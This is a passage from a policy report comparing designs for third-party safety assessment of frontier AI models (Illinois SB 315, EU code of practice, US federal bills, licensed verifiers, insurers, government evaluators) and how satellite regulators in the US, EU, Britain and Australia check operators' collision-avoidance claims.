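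Neither state requires an audit. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the developer sets this policy itself, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but people may get hurt if governments wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and expects public bodies to check it. The state has so far done more to give companies this freedom than to check their evidence, and the Carnegie researchers accept that it still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The earlier state-commissioned report that proposed this approach had already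 called third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring outside checks. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They may do without the outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

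That last exception is a weakness, because a developer that finds no evaluator avoids outside evaluation and has little reason to help the market for evaluators grow. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to increase the supply of assessors through grants and competitions, and to expand governments' own testing capacity.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit duty applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with affiliated companies,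 had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The state doesn't license auditors. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits of the kind METR accepts would count. It also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or require the developer to disclose which other firms it approached.

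The auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and public reports, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, such as whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. But the developer decides in that framework which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had fully followed a lenient framework.

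The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The Act gives these officials no general right to the full text. This is a serious weakness, because the people who enforce the law may see only what the audited company chooses not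 to redact.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and about the lowest estimated price of an audit at assurance level AAL-2. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

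The law firm Cooley (2026) warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This risk gives developers a reason to prefer narrow audits, and auditors may have one too if courts can hold them liable for false assurance. One commenter told NTIA that, in that case, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An audit limited in this way could check whether a company published its framework on time, but not whether its model is safe.

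### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They signed the accord in September and set the deadline on 3 December, which left four weeks to find an auditor and agree on terms. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline.

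*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors with a government licence. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Members of both parties introduced the first version in July, but the Republican who led it, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill.
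- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses IVOs but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and test models against standards that the government sets. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

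Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would leave evaluators unlicensed and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

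Some states are trying out IVOs on a smaller scale. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five, whose certification would help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed this session.

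### Four designs

These laws and bills, and a proposal for compulsory insurance, offer four ways to organise assessment. The table simplifies them, since the details vary between bills.

| | Auditor hired by the developer | Licensed private verifiers | Insurers | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Compulsory liability insurance | SAFE AI Act |
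| Who selects the assessor | Developer | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Insurer, though the developer picks the insurer | Government |
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, through its premium | The public, or developers through a levy |
| Who supervises the assessor | Nobody in particular | Licensing authority | Insurance regulator | Ministers, lawmakers and courts |
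| What the assessor risks by being wrong | Its reputation, and perhaps lawsuits | Its licence | Its own capital | Public criticism |
| Who can block a release | Nobody, under the Illinois law | Government | Insurer, by refusing cover, if the law requires cover | Government |

### An auditor hired by the developer

This design can start quickly because it needs no new agency. A developer that arranges its own assessment can also adjust it to how close the model is to a dangerous capability, where people will use it and what expertise the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the right mix of outside assessments depends on these factors.

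An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a conflict of interest. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to write one. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same problem, even though plants there had to change auditors after three years, which Illinois doesn't require.

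A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would keep private assessors, but an independent non-profit fund would select and pay them. This addresses the main objection, because developers would no longer choose their own assessors. It works less well if only two or three firms are suitable. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of assessors to be very small at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety, while many AI researchers have never done a formal audit or aren't independent enough.

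Assessors can have ties to a developer even if it doesn't pay them. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, an independence standard from a group of AI evaluators, misses recent employment at a developer and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Illinois law has similar gaps. An auditor's staff only have to disclose their conflicts, and the law doesn't mention donors.

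These ties are common in a small field. An auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). An adviser to the Carnegie report now works at OpenAI, and one of its writers works at Anthropic. The report discloses both moves, and neither shows that anyone gave biased advice. A strict ban on past ties could exclude many of the people who understand the models. A waiting period before assessors may join a developer they have assessed would exclude fewer of them.

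Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may go easy on a developer to be invited back. A legal right of access could fix this, but a standard for evaluators cannot, because the developer would still control the invitation.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this design "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators, and AI developers must pay one of them for oversight. Dean Ball, the Carnegie adviser now at OpenAI, has argued for a similar scheme, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that lawmakers understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private verifiers work more closely with the technology and have to keep improving to win business.

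Fathom also wants verifiers to test the products. Its Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares an IVO's work to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a company kept its promises. Product testing would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law. But crash tests use an agreed speed, barrier and dummy, while it is still "notoriously difficult" to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

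An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with aviation, where others would help decide whether an aircraft could fly if Boeing found a structural problem in testing. But an outside authority gives limited protection if it hands most of the checking back to the manufacturer, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Competition among verifiers could then make verification less strict, since a developer can leave a strict verifier for a lenient one. Competition seems to have had this effect on New York's vehicle emissions tests.

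The usual reply is that the government can take away a lenient verifier's licence. Whether this threat works depends on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose it has *n* clients that are equally profitable. If it refuses to certify one, that client leaves and the verifier loses 1/*n* of its profit. If it gives the client an undeserved certificate and the government finds out, it loses all its profit. Refusing is better for business only if the chance of getting caught is higher than 1/*n*:

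- With 20 clients, a chance above 5% is enough.
- With two clients, the chance must be above 50%.
- With one client, even certain detection gives the verifier no financial reason to refuse, because it loses everything either way.

Frontier AI has few developers. If three verifiers shared the six companies in the White House accord equally, each would have two clients, and the government would have to catch more than half of all undeserved certificates. Disasters are too rare to expose that many, so the government would have to repeat a large share of the verifiers' tests itself, which would require the skilled staff that this design was supposed to make unnecessary.

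A single verifier would have less to lose by refusing, because the developer would have nowhere else to go. Fathom seems to recognise the problem. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that participation shouldn't be optional where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive market fits voluntary certification "more naturally" than compulsory. This is sensible, but it means giving up much of the original case for competition on the risks that matter most.

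If a certificate also shielded a developer from liability, the developer would have a strong reason to seek the easiest one to get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Connecticut's partial protection is safer than a full shield because a court can still hear evidence that the verifier missed something.

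### Insurers with their own money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An auditor earns the same fee whether or not its opinion is right, but an insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the damage. The insurer therefore has a reason to assess the risk accurately, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst of them. It would probably still hire technical assessors, but they would work for a client that loses money if they are too lenient.

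Insurers may not be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, never developed a good way to verify customers' security. But CSIS is mainly concerned with companies that use AI. A frontier developer's insurer could reduce this problem by demanding access to the model and its test records before offering cover.

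Insurers also lack data on AI catastrophes. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government should require insurers to price severe AI risks anyway, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. That would help insurers estimate how much a disaster would cost, but its likelihood would remain much harder to estimate.

Having money at risk is also slow to correct an insurer's misjudgments when disasters are rare. Suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover and puts the chance of a full claim at one in 10,000 a year. It expects to pay $100,000 a year on average. If the true chance is one in 1,000, it should expect to pay $1 million a year, but it still has a 98% chance of going 20 years without a claim. In the meantime, it could charge less than a more careful rival. And if the disaster caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would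 bear only 1% of it.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that frontier companies insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, and its members would review each other's incidents. Because the members understand the technology and would pay for each other's mistakes, they would be able and motivated to check carefully. But they are also rivals, so they might set entry terms that keep new companies out. They might also agree to overlook a risk that all of them take. A public regulator would have to approve the mutual's rules, particularly those on admission.

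### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for fees or future invitations. The law can give the evaluator access to anything relevant, and the same government can act on its findings. The evaluator can also apply standards that companies didn't write. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined organisations including Consumer Reports in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The government doesn't have to carry out those audits itself, but someone other than the developer has to decide what counts as passing.

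The main objection is that governments can't hire enough experts. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills as already one of the main problems in the British assurance market, and demand is growing. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits.

Frontier AI, though, needs fairly few assessors. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine one question. If a full yearly assessment took ten times as much work, six companies would need a little over 30 full-time assessors. That is a small team for a government agency, though developers can pay them far more. Private verifiers would have to recruit from the same pool, so using them wouldn't remove the shortage. A government could also share the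 work with allies that already have testing institutes.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals has a reason to approve their models. An aviation or space agency that also promotes its industry has a similar conflict of interest. If ministers can block releases, they could also use that power against a company they dislike. A fixed term for the head of the assessing agency, published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce both risks. A second opinion from private assessors would make a doubtful decision easier to spot.

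### Do audits favour big companies?

Under the Illinois law, the cost of an audit alone doesn't support critics' common claim that safety rules help established companies because smaller rivals can't afford lawyers and auditors. A basic audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, which would be 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold. The same audit would take 6% to 12% of revenue for a start-up with $5 million, but the law exempts it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a similar approach in the original FRONTIER Act, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

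A model isn't safer when its maker earns less, but the exemption would let a well-funded laboratory with an extremely capable model and no sales avoid the Illinois audit. Basing the audit requirement on what the model can do would make more sense, and small developers could get help with the fee if necessary.

The other designs are more open to the criticism that they favour incumbents. A developer that needs approval before release loses income while it waits, and a large company can survive a delay that would bankrupt a small one. An insurer might charge a newcomer more just because the newcomer has no track record. Incumbents can also gain from weak rules, by helping to write a standard that they already meet and that overrides stricter state laws.

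### Dividing up the jobs

Different bodies can choose, pay and supervise an assessor. The developer can reasonably pay, since it creates the risk and earns the profit, as long as it doesn't control who gets the money. According to a summary of their paper, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the US board that inspects the firms auditing listed companies. Such a body could license assessors, assign them to developers and repeat a sample of their tests. The power to block a release should stay with a public regulator, because a private assessor that could stop a product worth billions would come under heavy pressure. Compulsory insurance could follow once there is enough evidence to price it.

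The scope of an assessment matters as much as who hires the assessor. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an assessor assigned by lot and paid from a public fund would do little good if it only had to confirm that a company had followed its own framework.

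Illinois could fix some of this before the first audits in 2028. The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. Lawmakers could add the auditors' fees to that charge and have the state agency assign the auditors and receive their full reports. They could also have auditors judge whether a framework is strict enough, though Illinois would then have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

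## Who checks a satellite operator's safety claims today?

A satellite operator needs government approval to put its fleet into service, unlike an American carmaker, which can certify its own cars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise private companies' activities in space and to keep supervising them. Under a later convention, a government may also have to pay for damage that a company's satellite causes. The public authority approving the hypothetical company's 500 satellites would work mostly from the company's own analysis. Countries differ in who examines that analysis and how closely.

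### United States: what operators certify and what they demonstrate

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio links that American commercial satellites need, and it uses that power to set rules on debris and collisions. On 22 July 2026 it adopted new satellite licensing rules, Part 100, to replace Part 25. According to the FCC's summary (2026), the new rules speed up applications, set "bright-line criteria" for when a licence serves the public interest, and remove many older requirements. The FCC is also consulting on further changes, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). Much of the reform concerns business matters such as financial bonds, deployment deadlines and access to spectrum. *Ground Control to Major Reform* (Perry and Goel, 2026) lists these among the areas where operators must rethink their licensing strategy.

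The FCC highlights one safety measure, a duty to share space situational awareness data, which describes where satellites are and where they are heading. Sharing this data could help outsiders check an operator's claims. If the invented company shared its predicted positions and its estimates of their error, anyone with good tracking data could later see whether the errors were as small as it said. But the data wouldn't show which earlier versions of the system had failed their tests.

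Part 25 shows how much depends on whether an operator must certify a claim or demonstrate it. An operator certified that it would review every warning of a close approach and reduce the risk if necessary, but it didn't have to show how it would choose a manoeuvre. It did have to support other claims with calculations for each satellite, including:

- a probability below one in 1,000 of hitting a large object while in orbit;
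- a probability below one in 100 that small debris would prevent the satellite's disposal;
- at least a 90% probability of successful disposal, with a goal of 99% for large fleets.

In the first calculation, an operator could count the risk from large objects as zero for any period in which it would manoeuvre the satellite effectively to avoid them. The invented company could therefore have reported a very low collision risk by assuming that its learned system worked, which is the claim that most needs checking.

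Part 25 had no specific requirements for AI and no test for automated manoeuvring. None of the main changes the FCC announced for Part 100 would add a test of how a system chooses its manoeuvres.

The FCC can punish an operator whose claims turn out to be wrong. In 2023 it fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite well below the disposal orbit it had promised. Because the satellite had run short of fuel, Dish could not correct the orbit after the fine.

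Some members of Congress doubt that the FCC should judge space safety. In September 2022, the FCC was about to require operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties objected that Congress had not clearly authorized this. The FCC adopted the rule anyway. It bases its authority on its duty to license radio use in the public interest, and it has had debris rules since 2004. The objection has become more serious since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

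The critics have a reasonable legal point, but no other American agency is clearly responsible for regulating collision risk in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, not the daily manoeuvres of satellites. If a court stopped the FCC from regulating collision risk, the United States could have no regular check on that risk until Congress acted. An agency that fears such a ruling also has a reason not to impose new requirements, such as tests for learned systems.

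The FCC also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the industry to grow. In its summary of Part 100, it promises new tools to "promote today's space innovators", and its chairman welcomed "a golden age of space innovation" in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026).

### SpaceX's application for a million satellites

SpaceX's planned orbital data centres, known as Starmind, show how the FCC handles evidence from an operator. In early 2026 the company was seeking permission for up to a million satellites to provide computing power for AI, which is separate from using AI to steer them.

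Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh* reports that SpaceX committed to a collision-avoidance threshold of one in 100,000, stricter than common industry practice, and expected to dispose of more than 99% of its satellites successfully.

Both figures look less reassuring for a fleet of a million. If each satellite stayed on course once a year despite a one in 200,000 chance of collision, half the threshold, SpaceX should expect five collisions a year. A 99% disposal rate would leave 10,000 failed satellites, more than the Starlink fleet had in 2025. Those in the lowest orbits would burn up within a few years, but those above about 1,000 kilometres could stay there for centuries.

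SpaceX's good record with Starlink deserves some weight, but it is limited evidence about a million satellites. The new fleet would have about 100 times as many satellites as Starlink and more than 10,000 times as many possible pairs, though most pairs would never come close if SpaceX arranged the orbits well.

Several bodies examined or commented on SpaceX's orbital data center application. NASA raised concerns about collisions, debris and disposal, and SpaceX (2026) replied that it was working directly with the agency on them. Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on the sustainable use of space, wrote *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026). The FCC asked when SpaceX would submit missing information about debris.

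SpaceX answered that it had provided a "high-fidelity analysis" of collision risk for orbits below 600 kilometres, where it would start. It said it would provide more information about the higher orbits before using them, and asked the FCC to approve the entire fleet on condition that it filed this information. If the condition only requires filing, SpaceX can launch regardless of what the analysis shows, whereas requiring FCC approval first would let the agency stop the launches based on the evidence.

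The FCC's process gave outsiders a chance to find mistakes, but it didn't require an independent assessor to repeat the collision analysis with a separate model. NASA has the expertise to do that, but it relies on SpaceX to fly its astronauts. In this case it could also only comment, because the decision was the FCC's.

### The EU's proposed qualified technical bodies

The European Union wants to add a technical assessor between the operator and the authority. Its member states currently license satellites under their own laws, which 13 of them have, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). This is the draft EU Space Act of 30 March 2026, one of several versions that national governments have negotiated. It would set common rules and work as follows:

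1. The operator applies to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment, and supplies evidence that it meets the rules.
2. A qualified technical body (QTB) assesses that evidence and gives the authority an opinion.
3. The authority takes the opinion into account and decides within 12 months, not counting time spent waiting for missing information.

For satellites that the EU itself owns, the European Commission decides, and the EU's space agency gives the opinion.

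Unlike a notified body for machinery or medical devices, a QTB couldn't issue the certificate. In principle, this protects against a lenient assessor, because the authority can reject its opinion. But under the draft, authorities are expected to rely on QTBs' expertise in most cases. An authority without its own satellite engineers would find it hard to reject a favourable opinion, so the QTB might make the decision in practice.

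A member state's QTB could be part of its national authority, a national space agency, the EU's space agency, an international organisation such as the European Space Agency, or another member state's QTB. It wouldn't have to be a public body. Other member states and the Commission would have two or three months to object to a new national QTB.

The draft's rules on independence are fairly strict. A national QTB must be independent of the operator, its competitors and any other company with an economic interest in what is being assessed. It may not provide consultancy that could compromise its judgement, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they do or on the results. A national space agency could still have a conflict of interest if it also promotes the country's satellite industry. Where one authority has both roles, the draft asks for arrangements to prevent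 conflicts and for the roles to be separated "where necessary".

If a country has designated several QTBs, the applicant chooses one. The draft's list of what an application must contain doesn't include which other QTBs the applicant approached. Randomly assigning the QTB would be an easy improvement wherever several are competent.

Access to evidence would depend partly on the authority, which could demand documents and underlying evidence, inspect an operator's premises, and delegate technical supervisory powers to the QTB. A QTB without those powers might have to ask the authority to obtain records of failed tests, which it could do only if it knew the records existed.

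### One satellite for the whole fleet

An operator could certify a constellation with one application if the satellites had the same mission requirements and a similar design. The authority would certify one satellite, and the certificate would cover all of them.

This makes sense for fuel tanks and batteries, since an assessor would learn little from examining the same design 500 times. It works less well for a learned system that chooses manoeuvres, which might run on the ground and control the whole fleet. Its hardest cases could involve several satellites at once, and a fault could affect all 500 on the same day.

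The draft does have some rules for whole fleets. Operators of ten or more satellites must check for collision risks every day and take measures to prevent collisions within their own fleet. Operators of 100 or more must also analyse the collision risk after a year of operation and compare it with the figure they gave when they applied. This comparison would be a useful check on an optimistic forecast, although the operator would still write the report.

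The draft is weaker on updates. The operator must report changes to a satellite that may affect its compliance, and it may not launch new satellites until the authority has confirmed that the certificate is still valid. A launch ban does little to control software updates on satellites already in orbit. The authority could suspend the certificate, but the draft doesn't clearly require the operator to wait for a decision before installing an update. If the invented company retrained its system every three months, it could install four versions in the 12 months allowed for the original decision.

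### Required automation without a test for it

The draft requires any fleet of 100 or more satellites to be designed and operated in a way that allows automated processes in collision avoidance. The invented company would therefore have to make some automation possible, but no rule specifies how well the automation must perform.

Automation would also give others less warning of a manoeuvre. An operator without an automatic system must send its satellite's predicted path to the EU's collision-avoidance service a day before a planned manoeuvre, while an operator with one need only do so "as soon as possible". The looser deadline is realistic because an automatic system may decide late, but it leaves others less time to notice a mistake.

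The draft does set requirements for the manoeuvre itself. When two manoeuvrable satellites are due to pass dangerously close and one has to move, the manoeuvre must:

- give the greatest consideration to protecting spacecraft with people on board;
- bring the collision risk to at least ten times below the level that triggers an alert;
- avoid creating unreasonable risks of other close approaches.

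The second requirement shows why someone must check the operator's assumptions. The operator and the EU's service agree on the alert level. If they chose one in 10,000, a manoeuvre would have to reduce the risk to one in 100,000 or lower. In the earlier example, the invented company calculated a remaining risk of one in 1.3 million, which passes easily. With the larger position errors the assessor found in disturbed solar conditions, the risk was one in 13,000, which fails. The draft requires operators to provide "realistic" error estimates, so a QTB would have a legal basis for challenging the company's figure.

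EU operators would also have to subscribe to the collision-avoidance service, which is free and uses the tracking sensors of a partnership of EU countries. The service may be a better safeguard than the QTB's opinion because it continues after approval and doesn't rely only on the operator's data. On request, it would tell the national authority whether an operator was meeting its duties.

The service would also help two operators agree on which satellite should move, and recommend a plan if they couldn't. That addresses the danger of both satellites dodging in the same direction. But the draft gives the operator of a satellite in low orbit up to eight hours to respond to a call, and two automatic systems could have acted by then.

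The draft has no specific requirements for AI in collision avoidance. Its introductory recitals mention AI only in a list of strategically important technologies. The closest rule requires providers of collision-avoidance services to estimate collision probabilities with techniques whose soundness is "generally accepted". A new learned method for estimating these probabilities might fail that test, but the test wouldn't apply to a learned system that takes the probabilities from a standard formula and then chooses a manoeuvre.

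A country could fill this gap. The authority that certifies an operator may apply stricter safety rules if they are objectively necessary, and it could perhaps use this power to require separate tests of a learned system. Other member states would have to accept its certificate and couldn't add their own safety rules on matters the Act covers. An operator could therefore avoid a strict authority by moving its main establishment, much as a carmaker can choose where to seek approval for an automated vehicle.

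American operators that serve European customers would normally apply to the Commission, and the EU's space agency would assess them. If the Commission decided that American rules were equivalent to the EU's, an American authorisation would be enough. The quality of the FCC's checks would then matter in Europe too.

### Three rewrites and no agreement

The Commission proposed the Space Act in June 2025. In December, governments asked for a thorough rewrite with simpler rules, clearer lines of authority and fewer unnecessary costs, according to de Selding's *Back to square one*. A progress report from the Council of the EU (2025), where governments negotiate EU laws, had already listed the role of the QTBs among the points to clarify.

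Cyprus chaired the negotiations in the first half of 2026 and produced the March draft. The draft deleted the detailed procedure for national authorities and QTBs, leaving each country to design its own, as the Council of the EU explained in a May progress report. It also dropped a requirement that national QTBs be public bodies, and allowed countries to use one another's QTBs. These changes could bring in more assessors, which would help small countries with little expertise. They also make it harder to predict how thorough an assessment will be, because two countries could apply the same safety rules using very different procedures.

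E+H's *Sustainability in Orbit*, a law firm's analysis, says the March draft turned a "largely declaratory" provision on orbital traffic into duties that operators must carry out. Under the Commission's proposal, according to E+H, QTBs would also have issued certificates for the environmental footprint of space activities. They lost that task when the March draft dropped the footprint declaration required of operators.

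On 29 May ministers decided that the proposed EU Space Act wasn't ready and passed it to Ireland, the next chair of the negotiations. De Selding names three unresolved issues in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*: governments' control over military satellites, satellites with both civil and military uses, and operators from outside the EU. "There is still a great deal of work to do," the Cypriot minister said in Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*. Governments also wanted to know how the Act would affect their liability under the space treaties. This is a fair concern, because a country might have to pay for a collision involving a satellite that another country had certified.

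The European Parliament has moved faster. Its industry committee backed the EU Space Act on 19 November 2026, with 72 votes in favour according to Secolo d'Italia's *Space Act, sì dall'Europa con un voto schiacciante* (2026). The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports that the committee's position covers collision risk, cybersecurity and debris, and adds a network for sharing information about threats. Supporters such as the centre-right EPP Group presented the vote as a boost to competitiveness, as in the group's statement *EPP boosts competitiveness in space*.

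EU governments still haven't agreed on the proposed Space Act and rejected a third rewrite in December, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026). Parliament and the governments must approve the same text before it becomes law, so the QTBs may change again or disappear.

Even a quick agreement would have little effect for years. Under the March draft, the Act would apply three years after it enters into force, and satellites launched before then would be exempt. If it entered into force in 2027, operators wouldn't need certificates until 2030, and the invented company could keep flying its 500 existing satellites without them. Some satellites already in development would have until 2035.

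### Britain: the regulator does its own assessment

In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) assesses applications for orbital licences and decides whether to grant them. The operator supplies the evidence, including how it will avoid collisions and dispose of its satellites, and the CAA's own specialists review it. British law requires no separate body like the EU's qualified technical bodies (QTBs).

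Having the CAA's own staff review safety claims avoids some of the problems with outside assessors. The applicant can't choose a lenient reviewer, and the people who find a fault work for the body that can refuse the licence. The quality of the review depends on whether the CAA can hire people who understand both learned systems and orbits. British orbital licensing has no AI-specific requirements to guide them.

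In 2025 the CAA tried a different approach, a regulatory sandbox, for missions in which one spacecraft deliberately flies close to another, for instance to repair it or remove it from orbit. The usual evidence on collision avoidance doesn't fit these missions, because the spacecraft are meant to get close. In a sandbox, a regulator and companies work through a new kind of product together before the regulator has to make a formal decision.

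A sandbox lets the regulator ask for evidence while the company can still change the design. But staff who have helped a company decide what evidence to produce may later be reluctant to call that evidence inadequate. The CAA could reduce this risk by having different people assess the formal application.

The EU's March draft is more specific about close approaches than about ordinary collision avoidance. A servicing spacecraft must be able to assess the risk of hitting its client in real time and start an avoidance manoeuvre by itself. For most kinds of service, the operator must also test the system in orbit before the first job, as long as the test endangers nobody else. These rules cover both learned and conventional autonomous systems.

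### Australia: assurance inside a defence programme

Australia's defence space programme uses independent safety assurance, an arrangement closer to NASA's independent checking of its own projects than to licensing. The defence department is the customer, so it can require access to test records in its contracts and reject a system if the contractor withholds them. A licensing authority that first learns of a satellite from the application has fewer opportunities to ask for evidence.

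Separation from the contractor isn't enough for an assurer inside a defence programme, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed. The department also wants the system in service, so the assurer needs to be able to report to someone who isn't responsible for delivering the project on time.

This kind of assurance covers safety in general and isn't specific to AI. It doesn't apply to commercial fleets, which come under a separate civil law. An Australian company that launches a satellite from abroad needs a permit under that law and must submit a strategy for limiting debris.

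| Regime | Who examines the operator's evidence | Who decides | Specific requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial satellites | FCC staff, with comments from other agencies and the public | FCC | None in Part 25 or among the main changes announced for Part 100 |
| Proposed EU Space Act, March 2026 draft | QTB | National authority, or the Commission for EU-owned satellites | None for collision avoidance, though large fleets must allow automation |
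| United Kingdom | CAA staff | CAA | None |
| Australian defence space programme | Independent safety assurers | Defence department | General safety assurance, not specific to AI |

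## Would third-party assessment work for AI that steers satellites?

None of these regimes has a test for a learned system that chooses manoeuvres. Satellites already make hundreds of thousands of automatic avoidance manoeuvres a year, but most seem to rely on conventional software. Regulators could therefore still decide how to assess learned systems before many operators depend on them. They could start from the assessments that frontier AI developers have begun to accept, though they would have to change them considerably.

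### How much of collision avoidance is automatic?

SpaceX's Starlink is by far the largest automated fleet. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to 31 May 2026. They move when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry's usual trigger is 1 in 10,000.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and two other organisations, explains how the onboard software works. About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculates its position and its path over the next 48 hours. It compares that path with the predicted positions of nearby objects, which the US military updates every eight hours. If the collision risk is too high, the software changes the planned manoeuvres and checks again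 until the risk is below the limit. The process described does not involve machine learning.

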